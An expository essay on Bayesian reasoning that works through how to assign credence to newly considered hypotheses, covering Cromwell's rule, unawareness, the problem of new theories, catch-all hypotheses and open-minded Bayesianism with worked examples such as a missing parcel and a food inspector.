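# Assigning probability to hypotheses never considered before, and what follows when the stakes are vast

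## Credence, updating and expected utility

Bayesian reasoners hold beliefs in degrees. They might give rain a probability of 0.7, for example, and they revise that number by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have worked out the rule in detail for reasoners who start with a complete list of the possibilities, but real people rarely have one. When a physicist hears of a theory she had never imagined, or a stranger makes an offer nobody foresaw, the new hypothesis has to be given a probability. A small error in that probability usually matters little. But when the hypothesis concerns an enormous gain or loss, a decision can depend on whether the probability is one in a billion or one in a trillion, and hardly anyone has reliable instincts about the difference.

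### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose Maya expected a parcel on Monday, and on Monday evening her doorstep is empty. She thinks of two explanations. Either the courier is running late, or the courier delivered the parcel and someone stole it. Delay seems much more likely to her, so she gives it a credence of 0.9 and gives theft 0.1.

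*The Philosophy of Statistics* (Lindley, 2000) explains what it means to believe something to degree 0.1 by comparing the belief with a standard, as one measures length against a ruler. Suppose someone draws a ball at random from an urn of 100 near-identical balls, 10 of them red. If theft seems to Maya exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball, her credence in theft is 10/100. Lindley assumed only that it makes sense to attempt this comparison, not that people find it easy. He noted that offering a prize is a natural way to test it, but that a prize means little to someone fleeing a nuclear explosion. The method therefore works only if one can separate how uncertain an event is from how good or bad it would be, which is easy for parcels but harder for catastrophes.

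Credences over a list of possibilities must sum to 1 when the list is exclusive (no two can be true together) and exhaustive (at least one must be true). The best-known argument for this is about betting. Suppose Maya gave delay 0.75 and theft 0.30, the same numbers as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. If her credences fix the prices she finds acceptable, she will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the parcel was delayed, and $30 for one that pays $100 if it was stolen. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she spends $105 to get back $100 and loses $5 whatever happened to the parcel. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

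The argument has weaknesses. Someone who hates gambling may refuse a bet on something she is nearly sure of, and losing money seems an odd reason to call a belief mistaken. Some Bayesians therefore argue from accuracy instead, showing that for any credences that break the rules, there is another set that would have been closer to the truth however things turned out. Either way, it matters whether the hypotheses are exhaustive, because Maya's 0.9 and 0.1 leave no probability for a third explanation.

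### Learning from evidence

On Tuesday a neighbour tells Maya that a package vanished from her own doorstep the day before. How probable was this news under each explanation? Thieves tend to work a whole street, so Maya puts it at 0.6 if a thief took her parcel and at 0.1 if the courier is merely late. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 6. Her credence before the news is the prior and her credence after it is the posterior, and in the language of odds a single multiplication takes her from one to the other:

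posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

theft : delay = (1 : 9) × 6 = 6 : 9

Odds of 6 to 9 mean 6 parts in 15, so her credence in theft rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

The rule behind the shortcut is conditionalization. On learning E, and nothing beyond E, a reasoner's new credence in H is her old credence in H given E:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E), as long as P(E) is not zero

It helps to see it as two steps. Before the neighbour spoke, Maya's credences divided over four combinations:

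| | Neighbour lost a package | Neighbour did not |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Delay | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The news rules out the possibilities in the right-hand column. The remaining numbers add up to 0.15, so Maya divides each by 0.15 to bring the total back to 1, and gets 0.4 and 0.6. The ratio between them is still 6 to 9. The odds form is popular because it avoids P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, which is often hard to estimate. As Lopez explains in *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*, P(E) cancels when one compares two hypotheses on the same evidence.

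### Why a zero never moves

Conditionalization can raise a small credence a long way, but it cannot raise a credence of zero at all. The proof takes two lines:

1. "H and E" is never more probable than H alone, so P(H and E) ≤ P(H).
2. Divide both sides by P(E), which is above zero: P(H given E) ≤ P(H)/P(E) = 0/P(E) = 0.

If Maya had started out certain that no thief ever visits her street, neither the neighbour's story nor a video of a man carrying off the box would have raised her credence in theft above zero. Odds of 0 to 1 multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still 0 to 1. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* expresses the same fact in logarithms. On that scale, each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a finite amount, and a probability of zero is at minus infinity.

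The inequality in the second line also limits how far evidence can raise a very small prior. If a hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, evidence that had a one in a thousand chance of turning up cannot raise its probability above one in a thousand. Raising it to one half requires evidence that had a probability of two in a million or less, which in odds terms means a likelihood ratio of about a million. A clear photograph can be that strong, so even a tiny prior can be overcome.

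The problem is worse when the evidence itself had probability zero, because conditionalization then requires dividing by zero and gives no answer. In *Believing the Unbelievable*, the philosopher of science John Earman calls the standard updating rules "hamstrung" in these cases and judges that the proposed repairs bring only temporary relief.

### Cromwell's rule

In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) recommends that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should be given probability zero. He named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who had urged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be wrong. In a passage that appears in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, Lindley gives the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of perhaps one in a million, because if the probability were zero, even an army of astronauts returning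 with samples would leave the doubter "unmoved".

Lindley's rule against assigning probabilities of 0 or 1 exempts anything logic can settle. For example, a long enough calculation determines the millionth digit of pi, after which the other nine digits should get probability zero. The rule therefore covers contingent propositions, which logic alone can't show to be true or false. Philosophers call nearly the same requirement regularity.

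Few people assign a probability of zero on purpose, but Lindley's main example shows how they can do it without noticing. A scientist treats a string of 0s and 1s as tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred 0s in a row, she still gives a 1 on the next toss a probability of one half, because her model doesn't allow for a biased coin. Letting the bias vary accounts for the run of 0s, but on a strictly alternating string she keeps predicting one half because half the digits so far are 1s. She then lets each digit depend on the one before, but this model can't capture a repeating 011. Each model in the series gives zero density to patterns that the next one allows. Lindley advised working with a simple model while it fits the data and being ready to drop it, but the change goes smoothly only if the alternatives had some probability from the start.

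John Kemeny and Abner Shimony gave a betting argument for regularity too. If Maya has zero credence in theft, she is certain of delay, so she will pay the full $100 for a ticket that returns $100 if the parcel is late. At best she breaks even, and she may lose the $100. This is weaker than a Dutch book, which guarantees a loss, and someone who really is certain will not mind the risk.

The most serious objection to regularity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology, concerns infinite lists of hypotheses. Suppose someone spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin from 0 to 1, so that her credence in any range of biases equals the length of the range. The hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair is a single point with no length, so she gives it zero credence, yet she doesn't seem irrational. Some defenders of regularity answer with infinitesimals,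 numbers above zero but below every ordinary positive number. Others accept the zero and hold only that a fair coin is still more probable than a contradiction. Lindley had confined his rule to finite lists and asked, in the continuous case, for a probability density that is never zero. The finite version is enough for missing parcels and for most claims people might make to each other in conversation.

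Conditionalization also creates new zeros. Once Maya has updated on the neighbour's story, she gives zero credence to the proposition that the neighbour lost nothing, although she might have misheard. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, under which experience can raise the credence in E to, say, 0.95 while the ratios among the possibilities inside E, and among those outside it, stay the same. This rule avoids the new zeros, but it also works by rescaling credences, so any possibility that already had zero credence stays at zero.

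*Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (Basieva, Pothos and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on whether people update as Bayesians do. Participants read about a woman whose jewellery disappears from an unsecured box and rated how likely each character was to be the thief. The researchers had written the story so that her husband and son were beyond suspicion. They then supplied a strong motive for one of the characters whom readers had ruled out. In 20% of cases, participants went from zero to high confidence in a single step, which no Bayesian can do. Basieva and colleagues take this as a reason to model human judgement with the mathematics of quantum theory. But a participant who writes 0 beside the husband's name may mean "not worth thinking about", which is a small probability rather than zero. If so, the experiment is no objection to conditionalization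 as a standard for good reasoning, but it is a reason not to take people's stated zeros literally.

Cromwell's rule has a large gap, because any probability above zero satisfies it. Lindley suggested one in a million for the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese, but one in a trillion would also have satisfied the rule.

### Acting on credences

The size of a small credence starts to matter once credences guide action. The usual guide is an act's expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An expected-utility maximiser picks the act with the highest total.

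Suppose the parcel holds a birthday present for Saturday. If Maya orders a replacement, she loses 30 units of value whether or not the original arrives. If she waits and the courier is late, she loses nothing. If she waits and a thief took the parcel, she has no present to give, which she counts as a loss of 100.

| | If theft | If delay | Expected utility on Monday (theft 0.1) | Expected utility on Tuesday (theft 0.4) |
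|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a replacement | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Wait | −100 | 0 | −10 | −40 |

On Monday she should wait. After the neighbour's news she should order, and the switch comes at a credence of 0.3.

Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to a person, which can differ from its value in money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* repeats an example from Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, and so an average payout of 10,000. It may be sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket but not for a pauper, because each extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many.

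Ranking the outcomes from best to worst is also not enough. The same entry gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the utilities are 10 for walking dry and unburdened, 5 for dry with an umbrella and 0 for wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, by 4.4 to 4. So the distances between outcomes need a meaning, which decision theorists usually define through preferences between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility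 is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. On this approach, calling one prize a thousand times as great an improvement as another is a claim about which risks a person would take to get it.

The chance that five cards from a shuffled pack form a royal flush is 1 in 649,740. A free ticket that pays 649,740 units of utility on a royal flush has an expected utility of exactly 1, the same as one unit for certain. If the prize is a hundred times larger, the ticket's expected utility is 100. A tenfold rise in the payoff always makes up for a tenfold fall in the probability, and the formula has no threshold below which a probability stops counting. If there is no limit on how good an outcome can be, then for any credence above zero, some payoff is large enough to outweigh every ordinary consideration. The probability of a royal flush can be found by counting hands, but a stranger's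 wild claim gives us nothing to count, and anyone who follows Cromwell's rule must still assign it a credence above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory.

On Wednesday it occurs to Maya that a neighbour might have taken the parcel in for safekeeping, but her credences in the two explanations she had already considered, 0.4 and 0.6, add up to 1. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz describes a similar problem in *The Problem of New Theories*. Someone finds pears in her fridge, which makes it more likely that a roommate went shopping, and she can update on that by conditionalization. Then she notices that the pears still have leaves on them, and thinks for the first time that a friend who grows pears may have visited. Conditionalization only rules out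 possibilities and rescales her credences in the rest, so it can't produce the new hypothesis or give it a credence. What credence should a reasoner give to a hypothesis she has just thought of? And what should she do when its payoff is so large that almost any credence would determine her choice, as in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger's implausible promise of a vast reward seems to oblige an expected-utility maximiser to hand over her wallet?

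## Never considered versus judged impossible

Before Wednesday, Maya had no credence that a neighbour had taken in her parcel, because she had not thought of the possibility. Philosophers and economists call this state unawareness. It differs from a credence of zero, even though delay and theft already used up all of her probability, because she had never ruled out a helpful neighbour.

In *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) describes living in Britain for almost a decade before realising that parents there choose middle names freely. Where he comes from, the father's first name determines a child's middle name. Another newcomer might have heard of the British custom but felt certain it was a joke, giving it a credence of zero. A third might have thought it just possible, with a credence of one in a thousand. None of the three would have expected a British friend to be choosing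 a middle name for her baby, so they would look much the same to an observer.

### Asking the bare question

Asking someone about a possibility is one way to tell whether they had judged it impossible or never considered it. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) study a buyer who hires a contractor without knowing his costs, such as an economics professor having her house remodelled. Suppose the contractor asks, "Have you considered that my costs could be this high?" Like the remark that his costs either are this high or are not, the question contains no information about what they are. If the professor is already certain that his costs are lower, she has no reason to change her mind. But if such high costs had never occurred to her, she now sees that her list of possible costs was incomplete, and she may reassess everything on it.

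Merely being asked about a hypothesis shouldn't change the mind of someone who gives it a very small credence either, because she has already taken the possibility into account. She differs from someone whose credence is zero in how she responds to evidence.

| State before | After "Have you considered X?" | After strong evidence for X |
|---|---|---|
| Credence of zero | No change | No change |
| Very small credence | No change | Credence rises |
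| Unaware of X | May form a credence in X | Can weigh the evidence only after forming a credence in X |

People usually have reasons for the questions they ask. In Francetich and Schipper's model, the buyer also considers why the contractor spoke up. If she has overlooked only high costs, a contractor who has them will always tell her, since otherwise she will offer him nothing he can accept, but if she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor will mention them. Being asked about X can therefore be evidence, which can change a small credence. To test for unawareness alone, the questioner must have no particular reason to pick X, like a stranger reading from a shuffled pack of cards.

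### Three contracts for one firm

Economists prefer to infer beliefs from choices rather than from answers. Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, quotes a referee who said it was "folk wisdom" among readers of this literature that unawareness is the same as probability zero, but who did not know whether this was right. Schipper replied with an example in which a buyer is considering a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. The seller can offer three contracts that differ only in the small print. The first two columns of numbers below are Schipper's payoffs to the buyer. The other columns show what each contract is worth to three different buyers, if utility increases linearly with the payoff.

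| Contract | Lawsuit | No lawsuit | Buyer certain of no lawsuit | Buyer with credence 0.01 in a lawsuit | Buyer unaware of lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: buyer bears the cost of a lawsuit | 80 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| 2: seller bears it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3: seller bears it, but buyer pays extra if there is no lawsuit | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80.2 | 100 |

A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but rejects contract 3. A buyer who is certain there will be a lawsuit is indifferent between 2 and 3 but rejects 1. Only the unaware buyer is indifferent among all three. No assignment of probabilities can reproduce her choices, because it would have to give zero to both a lawsuit and no lawsuit, and those two probabilities must add up to 1.

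Schipper proved the general result for people who maximise expected utility over the possibilities they are aware of. Such a person is unaware of an event exactly when her choices never depend on what she would get if it happened or on what she would get if it didn't. He also argued that no one can sensibly say "I assign this event probability zero because I am unaware of it", since anyone who says it is thinking about the event.

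This is a theorem with a worked example, and it would be awkward to test on real people. A buyer who reads contract 3 carefully will find the word "lawsuit" in it, so the test may remove the unawareness it was meant to detect. Schipper thought some evidence of unawareness might remain. Someone might choose option A over B and B over C, and then choose C over A because the small print in C gave her a new idea. If she now preferred B to A as well, an observer could tell that she had been unaware of something, though not of what. A full test of the theory would also require making people unaware again on demand, and no one knows how to do that. *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants saw lotteries with outcomes they were partly unaware of, but it tested whether the experience changed their attitude to risk. The case for the distinction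 therefore rests on the logic of the example, which seems to me strong enough.

### How the Bayesian ends up at zero anyway

Although unawareness isn't a credence of zero, a reasoner who follows the standard rules ends up at zero as soon as the new idea arrives. Romanovskiy sets out the argument, which for Maya goes as follows:

1. Before the new idea, P(delay or theft) = 1.
2. The neighbour explanation excludes the other two, so P(delay or theft or neighbour) = P(delay or theft) + P(neighbour).
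3. No probability exceeds 1, so if P(delay or theft) stays at 1, then P(neighbour) = 0.

Conditionalization would then keep the credence at zero. Romanovskiy points out that, by the same argument, physicists would have had to give general relativity a credence of zero when Einstein introduced it, and keep it at zero whatever they observed through their telescopes.

Maya can fix this by lowering P(delay or theft), but conditionalization cannot lower a credence of 1 or raise a credence of 0, so she has to use another rule. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) presents a logical model of agents who come to entertain new propositions. In the worst case, where an agent had given probability zero to anything being missing from her list, the model places no constraint on her new credences.

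### The problem of new theories

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty in 1980, in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, along with the related puzzle of how evidence already known can support a theory invented later. He wanted an account of why scientific arguments ought to persuade people, and he complained that Bayesians offered only "a theory of personal learning". He thought that one can nearly always find degrees of belief that make a scientist's inference come out right, but that finding them explains nothing. The complaint is stronger for new theories, because a scientist who has just heard of a theory has no earlier degree of belief in it.

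Glymour foresaw the reply that "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory", because it would already have a credence in every possible theory. He rejected this, arguing that even ideal scientific argument involves new theories. Romanovskiy adds that a standard of rationality should be able to guide people, or at least give grounds for assessing or blaming them, and that nobody can follow a rule that requires opinions about theories not yet invented. He does assume reasoners who see every logical consequence of what they believe, but knowing the content of future science is a different kind of power, closer to foreknowledge. One can define a prior over every hypothesis that a computer program can express, but nobody has the computing power to use it, so even if the reply is right about ideal reasoners, it doesn't tell Maya what to do on Wednesday.

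Some Bayesians don't think they need the reply. In *Probabilities for new theories*, Maher (1995) concluded that Bayesian theory can specify what sorts of method should be used to assign a probability to a new theory, and can allow the probabilities of older theories to change as a result. Any such method must go beyond conditionalization, for the reason just given.

Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, had already rejected the idea that a reasoner must foresee everything. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". He thought it preposterous to take the first to its extreme, which would require a person to consider every contingency and choose a single plan for her whole life. He advised confining attention to a "small world", a decision problem simple enough to examine completely.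 Maya's small world had two states, delay and theft, and her calculations within it were correct. Savage admitted he could not state criteria for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

Schipper reads Savage as distinguishing the two kinds of neglect, since a person's small world includes events to which she gives no weight but not events she has never conceived of. But as Aronowitz observes, the problem of new theories arises when one episode moves from one small world to another. Savage explained how to reason within each small world but gave no rule for moving between them.

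New hypotheses may come up too often to treat as exceptions. John Earman's *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) considers a proposal to apply Bayesian rules only to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles within a shared framework, and not to revolutions, in which they replace the framework. Earman replied that if a revolution occurs whenever probability moves to a new theory from the catch-all (the hypothesis that none of the theories named so far is true), then revolutions "occur with monotonous frequency" and Bayesianism applies to almost nothing. For example, the discovery of X-rays introduced a hypothesis that had not been on the list. Yet Romanovskiy cites the philosopher Ernan McMullin's view that it changed how physicists worked with cathode-ray equipment and what results they expected without overthrowing existing theories. Outside science,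 new possibilities come up even more often, whenever someone remembers another restaurant or another way a parcel could go missing.

### Refinement and expansion

The problem is worse for some kinds of new possibility than for others. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine someone deciding whether to go to a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. She thinks the film will be in French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, which makes four combinations. Then she realises that the dialogue could be easy or difficult to follow, which splits each combination in two. This is refinement, which divides possibilities already on the list. If she instead realises that the film could be a drama, she gains two combinations outside the original four. This is expansion, and it shows that her list was not exhaustive.

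The argument that forces a new hypothesis to zero works only for expansion. If she gave French thrillers a credence of 0.3, she can divide that 0.3 between easy and difficult French thrillers, and her old credences can still sum to 1. Conditionalization doesn't determine how to divide it, since she had no credence in either half. But she can give a drama a positive credence only by lowering her total credence in thrillers and comedies.

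Someone can also refine and expand at once, by thinking of both dramas and difficult dialogue. In a harder case, such as Aronowitz's leafy pears, the same thought counts as either, depending on the description. If the woman at the fridge had divided the possibilities into pears and no pears, distinguishing farm pears from shop pears is a refinement. If she had divided them into "my roommate shopped" and "nobody shopped", thinking of a visit from her friend Nina is an expansion. Aronowitz notes that philosophers usually treat the distinction as a matter of degree.

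Maya's parcel shows that the way possibilities are described can affect their probabilities. Suppose she had labelled her two possibilities "the courier is late", at 0.6, and "the courier is not late", at 0.4, and assumed that the second meant theft. The helpful-neighbour hypothesis would then refine the second possibility and could take a share of its 0.4, leaving the first at 0.6. Under her original labels, "delay" and "theft", the new hypothesis falls outside both, and nothing in the labels keeps delay at 0.6. But the doorstep is empty in both versions, and it would be odd if her choice of words on Monday settled how likely a late courier is on Wednesday.

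### New possibilities and unfinished deductions

People also change their minds when they work out what follows from things they already believed. Someone who calculates the millionth digit of pi learns which of the ten digits it is, but she doesn't become aware of a new possibility, because she already understood all ten.

Steele and Stefánsson's formal model suggests a way to distinguish the possibilities a reasoner is aware of from those she is not. She starts with a set of basic propositions, such as "the film is French" and "the film is a thriller", and has credences in everything she can build from them with "and", "or" and "not". She therefore counts as aware of French films that are not thrillers, even if she has never thought about them. Her awareness grows only when she gains a new basic proposition.

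The distinction is hard to apply when a person needs both a new concept and a proof. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) compares "It is raining or it is not raining" with "The axiom of choice implies that every vector space has a basis". Both are true in every possible situation, so in standard probability theory they are the same event, with probability 1. But someone who has never met set theory will accept the first at once and have no view on the second. To come to accept the second, she has to learn what the words mean, which looks like awareness growth, and follow a proof, which is deduction. A theory that assumes she already sees every logical consequence cannot represent the deduction, and one that treats the two sentences as a single event has trouble describing how she learns what the words mean.

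People can also be unaware of a hypothesis that combines familiar concepts. Steele and Stefánsson count the idea of a planet-wide greenhouse effect as a case of awareness growth, because before the twentieth century it was a new combination of concepts. "Electron", by contrast, was a new concept. A Victorian gardener knew about greenhouses and about the atmosphere, but he could not have formed the hypothesis by connecting what he knew with "and", "or" and "not". By the model's standard he was unaware of it, although he had most of what he needed to think of it.

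### Accommodating a theory and learning one

Aronowitz divides the problem of new theories in two. The accommodation problem is how to redistribute credences once a new hypothesis has come to mind. The learning problem is what happens when the hypothesis comes to mind, and whether a person can do that well or badly. Most proposed rules address accommodation and take the hypothesis as given, which follows an old habit in philosophy of separating the discovery of theories from their testing.

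Aronowitz doubts that the question of how to accommodate a new hypothesis can be separated so easily from the question of how it arose. Kepler, on one account, built up a physical theory in stages by analogy. Other people hit on theories by chance or on a whim, or hear them from someone else. If a hypothesis reached by careful reasoning deserves more credence than one that popped into someone's head, the right way to accommodate it depends partly on where it came from. A theory of rationality that ignores the origins of hypotheses could not then solve even the accommodation problem.

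A Bayesian can answer that the origin of a hypothesis is itself evidence. If Maya thought of the neighbour because she saw a card by the letterbox, she can conditionalize on the card, and if nothing prompted the thought, she has nothing to conditionalize on. But conditionalizing on the card requires a prior for the neighbour explanation, which she didn't have.

Psychologists have tried to describe how people arrive at new theories. Susan Carey argues that children begin with a few core systems, such as those for recognising objects and understanding other minds, and use them to make a first attempt at understanding an unfamiliar domain, then correct it. Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues suggest that people have abstract knowledge of the forms a theory can take, such as a tree of categories, and use it to generate candidates and judge how likely each is. As Aronowitz points out, both accounts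 require the thinker to have important knowledge already. They make the learning problem smaller but don't explain where the first hypotheses get their credences.

A reasoner who meets a new hypothesis also learns that her list may still be incomplete. Francetich and Schipper note that once the contractor has pointed out costs the buyer overlooked, the buyer must realise that she may have overlooked others, though she can't say what they are. In their model this suspicion changes nothing, because she has no way to act on it. They remark that regulators and chief executives often have to justify their decisions by saying exactly what they took into account, and that legislators seldom welcome a request for money for "something unspecific". Maya doesn't have to justify herself in this way, so after Wednesday's surprise she could keep some credence back for explanations she hasn't thought of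 yet.

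## Reserving probability for hypotheses nobody has named

The next time a parcel fails to arrive, Maya remembers that she hadn't thought of the helpful neighbour, so she assigns a credence of 0.5 to a late courier, 0.3 to theft and 0.2 to "something else". This catch-all hypothesis makes her list exhaustive even though she hasn't thought of every possibility. When it occurs to her that the courier may have hidden the parcel in the recycling bin, she can give that hypothesis part of the 0.2.

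| | Before the idea | After the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Late courier | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Theft | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Recycling bin | no credence | 0.05 |
| Something else | 0.2 | 0.15 |

Both columns add up to 1, so the new hypothesis need not have a probability of zero. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, trace the catch-all to Abner Shimony, who used it in 1970 to represent an open mind but advised against giving it a numerical probability. John Earman later compared the catch-all to a well of probability for theories not yet born, and described new theories as "shaven off" from it.

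Earman's first complaint about the reserve is that it runs out. Suppose each new hypothesis gets a quarter of what is left, as the recycling bin hypothesis did. After ten new hypotheses, the reserve has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.011, and the eleventh gets less than 0.003. Strong evidence can still raise the probability of a hypothesis with a low prior. Evidence can also replenish the reserve, because conditionalization may move credence to "something else" if every named explanation made the evidence very improbable. But to work out how much credence moves, Maya needs to know how probable the evidence is if something else is true.

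His second complaint is that shaving leaves the credences of the older hypotheses unchanged. In the table, a late courier stays at 0.5 and theft at 0.3. By contrast, when Einstein introduced special relativity, the rival theories of Lorentz and Abraham lost credence.

### Objections to the reserve

Many philosophers have a more basic worry, which is that nothing seems to make 0.2 a better figure than 0.02 or 0.6. Romanovskiy gives the fullest version of the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

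1. People arrive at a prior for a hypothesis either by judging how plausible its content is or by considering which bets on it they would accept.
2. The catch-all has no content beyond "none of the above", so they have nothing to judge.
3. A sensible person may refuse every bet on the catch-all because she has no idea whether it is true.
4. So there is sometimes no principled way to give it a prior.

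Patrick Maher had already challenged the second premise. He thought he could have opinions about the next theory in a field before anyone formulated it. For example, he could think it would probably not be simpler than the existing theories, and simplicity counts towards plausibility. Romanovskiy answers that scientists look at a theory's content to judge how simple it is and to weigh its simplicity against its scope and accuracy.

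The third premise is easier to attack, because experience sometimes does help us decide how much probability to reserve. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories better than the ones they accepted, which would justify a large reserve in fundamental physics. Romanovskiy grants this but doubts that such a record helps in every field. For example, researchers understand syphilis well but still disagree about whether it was native to Europe, came from the Americas, or evolved in Europe from an American ancestor. They can hardly use the failure of past theories of matter to decide how much credence to keep for a fourth account. Romanovskiy admits that he can't rule out some other basis for a number, so he concludes only that a principled prior doesn't always seem to be available.

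The likelihood causes more trouble. Suppose Maya finds a card by the door that reads "left in a safe place". She puts the probability of such a card at 0.8 if the parcel is in the bin, at 0.1 if a thief took it (he may have found the safe place first), and at 0.01 if the courier is late. Multiplying by her priors gives 0.04, 0.03 and 0.005. To get posteriors, she must divide by the total probability of the card, which includes 0.15 times its probability if something else is true. If that last probability is 0, her credence in the bin becomes 0.04/0.075, or 0.53. If it is 1, her credence becomes 0.04/0.225, or 0.18. She can't say where in this range her credence should be, although the odds of the bin against theft are 4 to 3 in either case.

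Sometimes the missing likelihood is easy to find. In an example Romanovskiy takes from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, the only named hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant. The catch-all is that she isn't, and the pregnancy test's false-positive rate gives the probability of a positive result if she isn't. But no one can look up the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would record a certain rare decay if the Standard Model of particle physics were false, because it depends on which unknown theory is true instead. Michael Strevens mentions using the average likelihood of the known theories, but dismisses the idea. New theories can make very different predictions from old ones. Special relativity, for example, made it certain that all observers moving at a steady speed would measure the same speed of light.

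It is also doubtful that people keep such a reserve. Someone wondering whether her partner will take her to an Indonesian, a Surinamese or an Italian restaurant often doesn't think "or somewhere else". Strevens argued that without a reserve, she is committed to betting at terrible odds that nothing new will turn up. For instance, she would have no reason to refuse a bet that costs her everything she owns if the restaurant is not on her list and pays nothing if it is. Romanovskiy replies that offering her this bet makes her think of other restaurants, and she can then turn it down. The bet shows that she should have a reserve once someone raises the question, but not that she needed one before.

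### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the catch-all has no definite prior or likelihood, and they build a theory, open-minded Bayesianism, that uses neither. In their main example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for *Salmonella* with a paper strip. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the legal precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five strips come out positive, and she then wonders for the first time whether the strips themselves were contaminated.

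| Hypothesis | Chance of one positive strip | Chance of five out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 |
| Unclean kitchen | 0.2 | 0.00032 |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | 1 |

If she began with equal credence in a clean and an unclean kitchen, she should now think an unclean one more than three million times as probable. But even an unclean kitchen would hardly ever produce five positives out of five, so she has reason to look for another explanation.

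Wenmackers and Romeijn identify each hypothesis with its predictions. "Unclean kitchen" becomes a probability function, which gives a probability to every possible sequence of test results. A vaguer hypothesis, such as an infection rate somewhere between 10% and 30%, becomes a set of these functions. The catch-all is the set of all probability functions not covered by any named hypothesis. It includes functions for every other infection rate, and also functions on which one infected dish makes the next more likely to be infected. The set is well defined, but because nobody has put weights on its members, it gives the evidence a range of probabilities instead of one number.

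They write τ for the prior of the catch-all, which can be anything between 0 and 1, and x for the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. Each named hypothesis gets the prior it would have had without a catch-all, p(H), multiplied by 1 − τ. Its posterior is

P(H given E) = (1 − τ) × p(H) × P(E given H) / [(1 − τ) × S + τ × x]

where S is the sum of p(H) × P(E given H) over all the named hypotheses. The inspector can't calculate this without τ and x. But if she divides the posterior of one named hypothesis by that of another, the square brackets cancel and so does 1 − τ. The ratio of three million to one therefore stands, just as Maya's 4 to 3 did.

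When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she needs a second update rule alongside conditionalization. It has four steps:

1. She splits the catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all.
2. She gives the new hypothesis the prior that, looking back, it should have had before the tests. If she treats all three named hypotheses alike, this is 1/3 on the supposition that one of them is true.
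3. She scales down the older hypotheses by a common factor, here from 1/2 to 1/3 each, which keeps the ratio between them the same.
4. She applies the old test results to all three.

Contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as an unclean kitchen. Assuming one of the three hypotheses is true, her credence in an unclean kitchen falls from almost 1 to about 0.0003, although she hasn't tested another dish. This offers an answer to Glymour's puzzle about old evidence.

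Wenmackers and Romeijn call this the vocal version, because τ and x appear in all the formulas. In their silent version, the inspector leaves out the catch-all and states every credence conditional on one of the named hypotheses being true. The silent version is simpler, but it lets her give a new hypothesis whatever posterior she likes, so the old evidence may have no effect on it. They recommend using the silent version most of the time and switching to the vocal version when adding a new hypothesis.

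The theory answers Earman's complaints. Because τ has no definite value, no one can say that the probability reserved for new hypotheses is running out, and a humble scientist may suppose that τ is very close to 1. Old hypotheses can also lose nearly all their probability relative to a new one, as the theories of Lorentz and Abraham did.

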